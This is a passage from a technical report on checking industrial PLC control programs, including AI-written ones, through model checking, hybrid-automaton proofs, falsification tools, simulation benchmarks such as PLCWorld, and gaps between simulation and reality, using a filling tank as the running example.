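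On the later version, detection fell to 49 per cent because nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplying variables together, made the formulas too hard for the solver. Changing the solver or its settings did not help. The tool still found all 50 harmful programs that depended on timers, so the arithmetic causes more of the difficulty than the number of scans does. The tool also detects only logic that stops a scan from finishing or breaks a stated rule. It would miss harmful logic that only changed a trip level, unless somebody had written a rule about that level.

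### The tank program with arbitrary readings

Model checking works much less well on plant rules because, as with fuzzing, closing the valve has no effect on the readings. If an engineer checks the filling program against the rule that `Level` must never exceed 2.00, the checker can set `Level` to 2.50 in the first scan. It then reports a violation for tank A, which is safe, as well as for tank B.

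An engineer might try to exclude impossible readings by assuming that `Level` never exceeds 2.00, but then the rule holds automatically and both tanks pass, including the one that overflows. A more careful assumption is that `Level` rises by at most 0.002 metres per scan, which is correct for tank A at full inflow. But this still allows the water to keep rising after the valve has closed, until it passes the brim. Both tanks fail again, because nothing in the loop links the valve's position to the water level.

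Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe a similar false alarm within a program. One module always passed the value FALSE to another, but the checker examined the second module alone and found a violation in which the value was TRUE. They could remove the alarm by stating what the first module guarantees and proving it from that module's code. This method can't establish how quickly the tank fills, because the program's code doesn't contain that information.

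The checker can still prove a rule about the valve command, namely that `InletValve` is FALSE whenever `Level` is at least 1.80 at the end of a scan. If somebody had typed 18.0 instead of 1.80 in the program, the checker would return a counterexample in which the reading is 1.90 and the valve stays open. The rule is worth having because a sanitiser would miss that error. But the proof is the same for both tanks, and tank B still overflows. Somebody has to choose the 1.80 in the rule, and the proof doesn't show whether it is low enough. Checking that requires equations for the water and the valve, joined to the program in the way that *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025) joins controllers to their surroundings.

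## Proof and search with a model of the equipment

A control program joined to equations for its equipment forms a hybrid system, in which sudden steps alternate with gradual change. The program computes its outputs once per scan, and between scans the water rises and the valve turns. Researchers often describe such a system as a hybrid automaton, a framework that Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced in *Hybrid Automata*. The automaton has a finite number of modes, each with its own equations for the physical quantities and its own conditions for switching to another mode. The filling tank needs three. Here r is the rate of rise at full inflow and s is the number of seconds since the valve began to close:

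| Mode | Rate at which the level rises | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Open | r | Closing, when a scan reads 1.80 metres or more |
| Closing | r × (1 − s/5) | Closed, when s reaches 5 |
| Closed | 0 | None |

Checking a plant rule is now a reachability problem, where the question is whether any run of the automaton can reach a state that breaks the rule, such as a level above 2.00 metres. One line of arithmetic was enough for tanks A and B, but a method that also works for other plants is much harder to find.

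### Why no algorithm can answer for every plant

Alur and colleagues report that reachability is undecidable even for very restricted kinds of hybrid automaton, so no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them. A PLC program alone avoids this problem in principle because its memory is finite, but a plant model adds unlimited memory because a water level is a real number and can have infinitely many digits.

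Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove the result by using such quantities to build an automaton that imitates a Minsky machine, a very simple computer with two counters. The machine can add 1 to a counter, or subtract 1 if the counter is not at zero. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever halts. The automaton stores a counter value c as 1/2<sup>c</sup>, so 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and adding 1 to the counter means halving the stored number. It can do this with two variables that start from zero, one rising twice as fast as the other. When the faster one reaches 1/4, the slower one is at 1/8. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an automaton reaches its "halt" mode could therefore tell whether any Minsky machine halts, so no such algorithm can exist.

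The theorem means that a tool has to restrict itself to simpler plants, sometimes give up, or rely on help from a person. It does not make any particular tank impossible to check, because no real tank holds its level to a thousand binary places.

The best-known simple class is timed automata, whose only physical variables are clocks. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) extended the decidable class to variables whose speed lies within a range. One of its examples is a tank whose level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second in one valve position and falls by 2 to 4 in the other. Reachability remains decidable as long as the automaton never compares two variables that have different speed ranges and always resets a variable when its speed range changes.

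An ordinary tank breaks the second condition because the water stops rising when the valve shuts but stays at the same level. If the level rises steadily while the valve is open, it behaves like a stopwatch, and Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch to timed automata makes reachability undecidable.

*On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a fixed limit on the length of the run makes the question decidable for variables with speed ranges, even without resets, if no variable ever falls. The filling tank fits this class if the model allows any inflow between zero and full while the valve closes. This simplification is pessimistic, but tank A still passes, with a highest possible level of 1.902 metres. A tank that both fills and drains is outside the class.

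### Proving the water-treatment program safe

Garcia and colleagues rely on a person to guide the proof. Their tool, HyPLC, translates Structured Text into a hybrid program, which describes the code and the plant in one notation, and can translate the control part back into Structured Text. The user has to supply the plant's equations. A theorem prover named KeYmaera X then checks statements of this form:

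```
A → [{ctrl; plant}*] S
```

The statement means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety rule S holds after any number of rounds of control and plant steps. Each plant step can stop at any moment up to the end of the scan period, so S must also hold between scans.

In the water-treatment case, raw water enters the first tank through valve V1, and pump P moves it through valve V2 into a second tank. The equations for the two levels, x1 and x2, are:

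```
x1' = V1 × f1 − V2 × P × f2
x2' = V2 × P × f2
```

Here x1' is the rate at which x1 changes, f1 and f2 are flow rates, and a valve or pump has the value 1 when open or running and 0 otherwise. Both levels must stay between a lower and an upper limit. In one of the counterexamples to the original code, the code runs the pump to keep the second tank from running low, which drains the first.

The repaired program shuts the inlet valve when f1 > (H − x1)/T, where H is the first tank's upper limit and T is the scan period. In outline, the proof for this limit assumes that the level is at or below H when a scan begins. If the program leaves the valve open, f1 is at most (H − x1)/T, so the water rises by at most H − x1 before the next scan and cannot pass H. If the program shuts the valve, the level cannot rise. In both cases the level is still at or below H when the next scan begins, so ordinary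 induction covers every later scan.

Garcia and colleagues proved that their translation rules preserve safety, but they did not formally verify the translator software. The proof assumes that the controller runs a single task on schedule and computes with exact real numbers. The equations also assume that each flow stays constant between scans and that valves act instantly.

Treating numbers as exact does little harm in a comparison such as `Level >= 1.80`, but it can hide errors in long sums. Suppose a program adds 0.001 cubic metres to a 32-bit floating-point total at every pulse of a flow meter. The total stops rising at 32,768, because the next larger number in that format is so far away that each new sum rounds back down. A transfer that should end at 40,000 cubic metres would never end, although a proof with exact numbers would show that it does. HyPLC assumes 64-bit numbers, with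 which the total would stop rising only at a much larger value. Garcia and colleagues suggest interval arithmetic as a remedy, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every result.

The instant valve is also a modelling choice, and the method would work with a slow one. For a valve that takes five seconds to close, the proof has to show that the level plus the rise from water still to come never exceeds 2.00 metres. The program must then command the valve to close whenever the level is above 1.948 metres in tank A or above 1.74 metres in tank B.

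The team also compared both programs with four days of recorded data from the testbed. Out of about 40,000 possible instances, the recorded valve and pump commands differed from the original program's logic in 439 and from the verified program's in 238. Most differences occurred during start-up or near the switching levels, which the real water level slightly overshot or undershot. The comparison measures how well each program matches the plant's recorded behaviour, not whether the program is safe.

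### Measuring how close a run comes to breaking a rule

A proof needs somebody who can find the right argument. Searching for a violation needs only a plant model that a computer can run and a measure of how near each run comes to breaking the rule. Signal temporal logic, or STL, provides such a measure along with a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. The rule that the tank's level stays below 2.00 metres for ten minutes looks like this:

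```
G[0,600] (Level < 2.00)
```

G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment, and the times are in seconds. The margin of a run, which researchers call its robustness, is the smallest value that 2.00 − Level takes during those ten minutes. A run obeys the rule if its margin is positive and breaks it if the margin is negative. Tank A's level peaks at about 1.852 metres, so its margin is about 0.148 metres. Tank B's peaks at 2.06 metres, so its margin is minus 0.06 metres. If "and" joins two rules, the combined margin is the smaller of their two margins, and if "or" joins them, it is the larger.

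A falsification tool looks for runs with ever smaller margins. Suppose the tool can set tank A's rate of rise to anything up to 0.10 metres per second. It tries 0.02 and gets a margin of 0.148 metres, then tries 0.05 and gets 0.07 metres. A higher rate seems to bring the water closer to the brim, so it tries 0.08 and gets minus 0.008 metres, which is a violation. Real tools vary many quantities at once and include random steps, because moving a quantity in one direction does not always keep shrinking the margin.

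### From a binary to a physical violation

Rampo, a 2024 tool by Tsujio and colleagues, is the most direct attempt described here to check a binary for physical harm. It takes a compiled control program, a plant model and an STL rule, and searches for runs in which the program makes the plant break the rule.

One of its test programs controls a drone that moves only up and down and has to stay below a height of 0.98. The program limits its reading x to between −1 and 1 and then computes a control signal u:

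```
x from -1 to -0.5:         u =  4x - 6
x between -0.5 and 0.5:    u =  2x + 9
x from 0.5 to 1:           u = -4x - 6
```

Rampo first uses angr to run the binary symbolically, as the Trusted Safety Verifier did with Instruction List, and extracts the condition and formula for each path. An SMT solver then finds the range of signals that each path can produce. Here the first and third paths give values from −10 to −8, and the second gives 8 to 10.

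The program can take a different path each time it runs. With three paths and ten steps, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible sequences, and Tsujio and colleagues wanted to avoid testing each one. Rampo therefore begins with a rough version of the problem and refines it:

1. It lets the signal take any value from the lowest to the highest that the program can produce, and asks the falsification tool S-TaLiRo for a run that breaks the rule.
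2. If S-TaLiRo finds one, Rampo works out which path the program would take at each step of that run.
3. It restricts the signal at each step to the range of that path and searches again.
4. If a violation remains, it connects the real program to the plant model and looks for a run that follows the same sequence of paths. Such a run is a true violation in the model.
5. If step 3 finds nothing, Rampo lifts the restrictions on the last steps of the sequence and searches nearby sequences. It then turns to those it has not yet covered.

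On the drone, Rampo found 14 violations with 50 calls to the search function, while S-TaLiRo alone found nine of them in 50 runs. Rampo took 191 seconds and S-TaLiRo 147. The team counts each sequence of paths as a separate vulnerability, so the 14 may share one cause. Either tool would have been enough to show that the program was unsafe, but Rampo's longer list is more useful for repairs, because a change that blocks one sequence may leave another open.

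Rampo's advantage in speed is clearer. The team also ran S-TaLiRo exhaustively, dividing the possible starting states into small regions and searching each. Rampo found the same number of violations 3 to 98 times faster, and its running time hardly grew as the plant model went from one variable to ten.

The engine case is closer to a real machine. A program with four paths reads a car's speed and engine speed and sets the throttle. At least one of the two speeds must stay below its limit. Rampo found one sequence of paths that breaks this rule. The team then let an attacker falsify the sensor readings by up to 2 per cent. Changing one reading alone led to no new violation, but changing both made the program take a different path at the third step and break the rule by another route. Ordinary sensor noise could have the same effect. Tests that used only perfect readings would miss this second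 route.

These programs are about a dozen lines of C, whereas the PLC binaries that Jia and colleagues studied contain hundreds of functions besides the control logic. The published tests do not show whether Rampo could analyse such a binary. With the right plant models, Rampo should find the overflow in tank B and no violation in tank A, but finding no violation would not prove tank A safe.

Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge this when they call Rampo "sound but not complete". They mean that the violations it reports are real in the supplied model, but it can miss others because S-TaLiRo searches partly at random. Rampo does not prove safety, so "sound" has a different meaning here than it did for k-induction, where it referred to safety proofs.

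### A successor that can rule out groups of runs

The group's next tool, *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025), can prove some sets of runs safe. It uses one neural network to predict the plant's next state and builds a second to compute the STL margin. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the margin for many runs at once. If the lower bound is above zero, every run in the set obeys the rule and the tool drops the set. S-TaLiRo searches only the sets that the bounds cannot settle.

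This works only if the bounds are reasonably tight. Ordinary networks gave such loose bounds that almost every group stayed unsettled, so the researchers used Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound. They write that the calculated region for their largest engine network was about 19 per cent larger than the one they found by sampling, but their table gives 1,900 per cent, which matches the volumes listed there. Loose bounds make the search slower, but they do not make a "safe" verdict wrong.

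The researchers tested RampoNN on a PLC-controlled water tank and on the engine, with a limit of three hours per run. S-TaLiRo alone found none of the violations that need a long sequence of steps. RampoNN found more violations than any other tool and reduced the time to find them by up to 98 per cent.

The researchers also used RampoNN to repair an engine program, which had to keep the car below 100 miles per hour or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. The first version had a single formula, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. The second version added a branch for speeds above 80, and RampoNN found a new violation as the program switched to that branch. The third version had four branches. RampoNN found no violation after 17 minutes, and the researchers considered the program fixed.

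That third version is the same code in which Rampo had found a violation a year earlier. RampoNN also found violations in the engine benchmark during its own speed tests, and the researchers list this code for that benchmark. These results can all be correct if the speed limits, starting states, lengths of run or engine models differed. Anyone using the result "no violation found" therefore needs to know exactly which rule and engine it applies to.

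A "safe" verdict from the bounds also depends on how well the network predicts the plant. Users must supply a limit on its prediction error. In the tests the network learned from simulations, so even a correct limit would not cover the difference between the simulator and a real engine. Like Rampo, RampoNN assumes that the program has no memory. Tsujio and colleagues say it could treat remembered variables as part of the plant state, though this would make the analysis harder.

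Other researchers are trying to use simulation to connect the controller's inner workings to a plant model. According to *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), most digital twins (software models of particular installations) treat the controller as a black box, so they miss a firmware flaw unless it changes a signal that reaches the plant.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

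HyPLC checks a program against a rule and a model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI systems in general. A "world model" describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The paper points out that the aim is often to verify what the outputs lead to (for a controller, a plant rule), but that without a world model one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs (an output rule).

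Such a guarantee does not depend on how the AI produced its output, which is a strong reason to want one for generated code. A proof that a tank cannot overflow holds whether an engineer, a language model or a saboteur wrote the program. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for such guarantees by comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspection probably also helped, but few people would want to build bridges without calculations again.

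Controllers are also a favourable case for the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have already written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, and that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design. They expect much more trouble with human users or the world economy. A model can still include people if it allows for a set of possible actions instead of predicting one. For a machine, this could mean proving that the rule holds whichever button the operator presses and whenever they press it.

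### Can the physical model be accurate enough?

Critics doubt that the model can be relied on so heavily. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used Python testing library, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

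For tank A, a proof of a few lines shows that the water stays below the brim if the valve closes in five seconds. Somebody has to time the valve to confirm that it does, and maintain it so that it still does after three winters. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on facts about the particular situation.

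One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. If tank A's valve takes 4 to 7 seconds to close and the level rises by at most 0.03 metres per second, the highest possible peak is 1.80 + 0.03 × (0.1 + 3.5) = 1.908 metres. The program passes for every valve and inflow in those ranges, even if nobody knows the exact values.

They also give a simple formula for models that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most e in each of n steps, a proved rule holds in reality with a probability of at least

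```
(1 − e)^n
```

At ten scans a second, ten minutes contain 6,000 steps, so for an e of one in a million, the probability is at least 99.4 per cent. A year contains about 315 million steps, and over that period the formula guarantees practically nothing. This limit is pessimistic, since a valve that closed on time today will probably do so tomorrow. Still, for equipment that runs for years, ranges like those for tank A seem more useful than a probability per step.

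Their most general reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing. This is convincing for controllers, because an engineer who approves the 1.80 after reading the code is also assuming something about the valve, but nobody else can check that assumption. The critic's alternative may also be similar in practice. Someone who asks what could go wrong with the tank will list problems such as a slow valve, a stuck gauge or a higher inflow, and a good plant model has to include the same things.

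The two sides disagree more on other subjects. The critic's example of a hopeless model is one that predicts whether a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", whereas a model of a tank needs a handful of measurements. The critic also broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

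### When an AI writes the proof

An AI model that writes a control program could also write the proof. A proof checker tests every step by fixed rules, so engineers would not have to trust the AI's reasoning. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of proof-based guarantees, describes a small example. An automated method extracted the algorithm a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

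Checking a valve program requires a model of the plant, unlike checking addition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also write world models, as readable programs that experts can audit. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

A proof checker would not detect an inaccurate model. If the AI assumes that tank B's valve closes in half a second instead of five, the calculated peak level is only 1.835 metres, and every step of the proof that the tank cannot overflow is correct. To find the mistake, an engineer has to check the assumed closing time against the valve's data sheet or time the valve.

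## Simulation against equipment models

Like a proof, a simulation needs a program and a model of the equipment the program controls, but each run covers only one starting state and one course of events. Because a simulation doesn't need an argument that covers every case, the model can be as complicated as a 3D production line with robots and conveyors.

Engineers simulated controllers long before AI models wrote controller code, mainly to save time during commissioning, the stage when the program first runs on the finished machine. *A Framework for Effective Virtual Commissioning* (Korpai, Szántó and Csapó, 2024) reports that commissioning can take a quarter of a project's total time, and that debugging software accounts for the largest share of commissioning time.

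### From a simulated controller to a real one

The simplest method simulates only the controller. An engineer loads the program into the vendor's simulator, sets the inputs by hand and watches the outputs. For the filling program, the engineer might enter a level of 1.79 metres, then 1.81, and check that `InletValve` switches off. This would catch a limit mistyped as 18.0. It can't reveal that tank B overflows, because the level is whatever the engineer types. Changing all the signals by hand is also slow and error-prone, as Korpai and colleagues found on a small conveyor system whose vacuum manipulator has four inputs and four outputs.

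In virtual commissioning, the program controls a simulated machine, and the simulator calculates the sensor signals from the program's outputs. Usually software imitates the controller too, which is called software in the loop. This is how So and colleagues tested their generated programs for Hyundai and Kia. VDI's *Virtuelle Inbetriebnahme*, a German engineering guideline, describes virtual commissioning as established in almost every branch of automation. If the simulator models each tank and its valve accurately, the filling program passes for tank A and fails for tank B.

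Nowinski, Eble and colleagues (2025) write in *Durchgängige virtuelle Inbetriebnahme* that virtual commissioning can reveal steps in the wrong order, unsuitable settings and wrong reactions to simulated breakdowns. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists several faults in robot programs that a check of the program's text can miss, such as a movement beyond the arm's reach or a gripper that never releases the part.

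Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the imitation controller with the real one. A cable or industrial network connects it to a computer that simulates the plant in real time, so the test includes the vendor's compiler, the firmware and the true scan times. This kind of test bench could expose the Rockwell firmware bug if someone tests a stop in mid-movement. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* checked AI-written programs only for logic and meaning. It leaves real-time behaviour, communication delays and recovery from physical faults to future hardware-in-the-loop tests.

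| Test | What is real | Errors it can add to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Controller simulation | The program | Wrong constants, swapped branches, missing cases |
| Virtual commissioning | The program | Collisions, overflows, badly timed movements, waits that never end |
| Hardware in the loop | The program, the controller and usually the network | Missed deadlines, communication faults, compiler and firmware errors |

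A test bench can also cause errors that would never occur in the plant. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a real Allen-Bradley PLC that controls the water level in the steam generator of a simulated nuclear power station. The simulator advances in steps of 50 milliseconds, while the PLC runs its control logic every 10 milliseconds. The team had to add a routine that freezes the PLC's calculations whenever the simulator pauses. Without it, the controller could keep adding up an unchanging deviation during a pause and then send extreme commands to the pumps and valves.

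The program tested against a model may differ slightly from the one that later runs in the plant. Nowinski and colleagues collected such problems from machine builders, integrators and engineers. Most plants have separate safety logic, for instance for emergency stops, and the simulation won't run unless somebody models its signals. Engineers can leave the safety logic out instead, but then they have two versions of the project. On hardware benches, the computer may not be able to calculate a large plant model fast enough. Engineers may then have to lengthen the controller's cycle times, which also creates a second version.

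### A benchmark of simulated machines

*PLCWorld*, published in October 2026, uses virtual commissioning to measure how well AI models write PLC programs. Half of its 100 tasks are motion-control tasks, which involve moving devices into position, such as stopping a crane trolley without leaving its hook swinging. The other half are material-handling tasks, which involve picking up, moving and passing on workpieces.

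*PLCWorld* bases its invented machines on relations that recur across 2,201 industrial project files, wiring diagrams, manuals and similar documents. For example, a table must not turn until every tool has withdrawn. An easy task involves one basic function, a medium task involves several functions of one job, and a hard task involves independent jobs that share equipment or space. In one hard task, assembly, inspection, rework and output all use the same turntable.

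Each task has several test conditions (473 across all tasks), which vary the starting state, the speed of the devices or the timing of requests. The AI model receives the permitted ranges but not the exact values. In one easy task, for example, the range for a gripper's closing time is 0.10 to 0.20 seconds.

That range matters for the paper's main example, a gripper that has to hold a workpiece before a lift raises it. A program might simply wait for a fixed time:

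```
GripTimer(IN := CloseGripper, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := GripTimer.Q;
```

`GripTimer.Q` becomes TRUE 150 milliseconds after the command to close. If the gripper needs 0.12 seconds, the program works. If it needs 0.18 seconds, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands still come in the right order, so a rule that the lift may start only after the gripper's closing command would find nothing wrong. A better program waits for the sensor that reports a held workpiece:

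```
Lift := Holding;
```

*PLCWorld* counts a program as successful if the machine reaches the required state in time, by a permitted sequence, and stays there for as long as the task requires. It separately records a safety violation if the program breaks any listed safety rule at any moment, even if the machine recovers and finishes the job.

### Testing the benchmark

Mistakes in the benchmark could make good programs fail or bad ones pass, so the team checked it. Four automation practitioners, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed all the task descriptions, and the team revised 18 of them. The team's reference programs succeeded without a violation under all 473 conditions. Seventy-two alternative programs also did so in 378 runs, which suggests that the scoring does not require one particular solution.

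The team also wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs. Under at least one condition, each triggered the rule it was meant to break. They then ran AI-written programs in a second, independent Structured Text system, and the two systems' verdicts on success and safety agreed in all 5,570 cases. This is good evidence that the benchmark executes programs correctly, but both systems used the same plant models, so it is no evidence that those models resemble real machines.

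### How the AI models did

Six AI models each wrote three programs per task, without tools, feedback or a second attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 per cent of easy cases and 84.09 per cent of medium ones, but in only 24.51 per cent of hard ones. A case here is one program under one condition. The results on hard tasks, in per cent, were:

| Model | Motion: success | Motion: violation | Handling: success | Handling: violation |
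|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.97 | 65.12 | 27.87 | 32.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.81 | 62.96 | 22.13 | 54.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.86 | 75.00 | 17.21 | 32.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00 | 72.50 | 4.37 | 53.10 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.00 | 50.00 | 1.64 | 61.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 37.50 | 0.00 | 57.14 |

By contrast, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 1.67 per cent of easy motion cases and in none of the easy handling cases. The violation rates count only programs that ran. GPT-4o's 37.5 per cent is the lowest in its column, but across all tasks only 219 of its 1,419 cases reached the simulated plant. The steep drop on hard tasks may have more than one cause. Hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, against 9 for the easy ones, so a model has to handle many more signals as well as coordinate jobs.

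Before each simulation, the benchmark checks that the program parses, has the required structure, uses only supported language features, declares its inputs and outputs correctly and never writes to an input. Of the cases that passed, between 31 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 88 per cent (GPT-4o) failed the task, broke a safety rule or both. Well-formed code can therefore easily be wrong, but these figures don't measure how much a model checker would miss, because the check uses neither formal verification nor an external compiler. *PLCWorld* also tested four pipelines that add such tools and found no consistent improvement in the simulated plant.

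The 31 to 88 per cent range also does not measure danger, because it includes programs that failed without breaking any safety rule. GPT-5.5's programs failed in 520 of the 1,393 cases that ran, and in 289 of those they broke no safety rule. The other 231, about 17 per cent of the total, included a violation. Some violations would matter more than others, since both a collision and starting a machine before the operator's request count.

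Programs often got stuck. Across all the models and pipelines, 73 per cent of the bad cases missed the deadline. When the team doubled the time limit for every program, only 45 of 2,429 such cases succeeded, so most of the programs were probably waiting for something that would never happen. Programs that finish the job unsafely are more worrying than stuck ones, which are often harmless, because a test that checked only the result would pass them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs broke a safety rule in 71 of their 758 successful cases.

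*PLCWorld* does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably do better. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on robot manipulation and found that its success rate also fell as tasks became harder, to zero at the hardest level, both in simulation and on a real robot. However, the benchmark used only three trials per task, and robot manipulation is quite different from writing a PLC program.

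The simulated machines are much simpler than real ones. They have response times, positions and sometimes quantities such as speed or mass, but no contact forces, bending or crushing. A workpiece is either held or not, so it can't slip slowly out of a weak grip. The team has not compared the machines' behaviour with measurements from physical equipment. The scoring also covers only listed rules under listed conditions, so a program that passes could still have an unlisted hazard.

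### What a series of clean runs shows

Suppose a program passes every simulated run. If it really fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A clean series therefore makes a high failure rate implausible. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
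n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, n runs would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

For 473 clean runs, the bound is 3/473, or about 0.63 per cent. For a million clean runs, it is three in a million. If operators fill a tank ten times a day, the smaller test is compatible with 23 overflows a year, and the larger one with about one overflow in 90 years. A company with a thousand such tanks could still have 11 overflows a year even if the code passed the larger test.

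The formula assumes that the tester draws each run at random from the situations the program will meet in the plant. PLCWorld's conditions do not meet this assumption, because its team chose them in advance. They are also spread over 100 tasks, so each program is tested under fewer than five on average. Even five random runs without a failure would only put one program's failure rate below 45 per cent. Repeating the same fixed conditions would not help, since a deterministic simulator gives the same result each time. If a tester chose closing times of 100, 120 and 140 milliseconds for the gripper, the program with the 150-millisecond wait would pass every time.

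Some faults appear only in rare circumstances. PLCWorld's faulty programs behaved correctly in 16 of their 739 runs because the conditions in those runs did not trigger the planted fault. An accidental fault can be much harder to find. Suppose the filling program leaves the valve open only if an operator acknowledges an alarm in the same scan that the level passes 1.80 metres. Tank A takes 90 seconds, or 900 scans, to fill to that level. If an alarm occurs in one filling out of a thousand, and the operator acknowledges it at a random moment, the fault occurs once in 900,000 fillings. A million random runs would have about a 33 per cent chance of missing it.

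If a tester suspected the alarm, they could trigger one in every run and would almost certainly find the fault within 10,000 runs. Falsification tools similarly concentrate on runs that seem likely to expose a fault. Both methods find faults better than random sampling does, but if they find none, the 3/n bound no longer applies to the plant's ordinary operation.

### Measured differences between simulation and reality

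Even a million random runs test the program only on the simulated machine. If the simulator's valve shuts instantly, the level in tank B peaks at 1.81 metres and the program passes every time.

Idealised components like this are normal in virtual commissioning, according to *Towards narrowing the reality gap in electromechanical systems* (Kuhn, May and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, from BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared a simulation with 22 minutes of signals from a real production line for battery cells. A lifter driven by compressed air left its bottom position 1.2 seconds after the command to rise, and its top position 1.3 seconds after the command to descend. The delays may come from the network, the air supply or the sensors.

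The lower limit of 1.74 metres just protects tank B if the valve responds at once. A delay of 1.2 seconds would flood the tank, because the level would rise towards 1.74 + 0.10 × (0.1 + 1.2 + 2.5) = 2.12 metres.

The recording also contained signals that the simulation never produced. For about a third of a second, a stopper on the line was neither open nor closed according to its two signals. Kuhn and colleagues call this state contradictory, but a stopper moving between positions would give the same signals. A program that treats "not open" as "closed" could act too early, and a simulated stopper that jumps between positions would not reveal the mistake. Each process step also took 4.1 seconds longer than in the simulation. The researchers point out that engineers can correct this by slowing the model down. Until they do, a programmer who sets fixed waiting times in the simulator may make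 them too short.

Five experienced engineers told the researchers about other faults that simulations tend to leave out, including worn parts, leaks, vibration and dirt on sensors. A tester can simulate the effect of a dirty camera lens, such as failing to detect a part that is there, even though nobody can predict when the lens will get dirty. The researchers had not yet measured whether adding such faults leads to better programs.

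Robotics has more direct comparisons, although *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that most results for AI agents that write robot code still come from simulation alone. In one exception, *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system reconstructs a scene in a simulator from a single recorded demonstration, such as stacking cups or opening a drawer. An AI agent then writes a control program and improves it through simulated practice. The finished program runs unchanged on the real robot, so any difference in results comes from something outside the program. On one robot, the programs succeeded in 97 per cent of simulated trials and 91 per cent of real ones. On another, success fell from 84 per cent in simulation to 33 per cent in real trials.

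The team also put deliberate errors into the simulated scenes. When the table was 2 centimetres too low, or objects were 10 per cent off in size, programs that had worked perfectly in the correct scene failed every time on several tasks.

Simulators seem to err mostly on the optimistic side. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran matching trials in simulation and on a real robot arm, mostly with learned control models instead of written code. Every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs of trials the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while the opposite happened in only 10. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily pushed it out of place. The benchmark's comparisons between control models carried over to the real arm, so a simulator may still show which of two programs is better even when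 its success rates are too high.

Programmers can close some of these gaps by correcting the code on the real machine. In Choi, Ye and colleagues' *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote programs that direct a humanoid robot's walking and reaching. One program's success rate dropped to 20 per cent on the real robot, then rose to 90 per cent after three rounds of revision based on recordings of its real attempts. Learning from failures is reasonable when a robot is pressing a button, but much less so when a failure causes an overflow or crushes someone's hand.

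All these comparisons measure whether a robot completes its task, not whether it is safe. A drone study, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), comes closer. It tried to reproduce in the field six faults that a fuzzer had found in simulation. Four appeared on the real drones. The other two came from differences between simulation and reality, so the simulator was unreliable for the geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, and the failsafe behaviour, both of which are meant to prevent accidents.

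Engineers can look for such differences before they trust a simulation. Sun and colleagues replay the recorded demonstration in each reconstructed scene and discard scenes that reproduce it clearly worse than others. An operator could check a simulation of tank B similarly by ordering the valve shut at 1.00 metre, where there is plenty of room, and recording how far the water still rises. A simulator with an instant valve predicts a rise of 1 centimetre, but the real water rises 26 centimetres. One recording cannot show how slowly the valve will close when it is old. Sun's team likewise could not learn the objects' mass or friction from a single demonstration, so they varied both during practice. A tester could vary the valve's closing time in the same way.

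## Where the safety rules come from, and what happens when AI writes them too

Proofs, searches and simulations all check a program's behaviour against rules that somebody has to supply. Some rules are obvious, such as keeping the water in the filling tank below 2.00 metres. Engineers find the less obvious ones through hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong, ideally before anyone writes the program.

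### Hazard analysis on the tank

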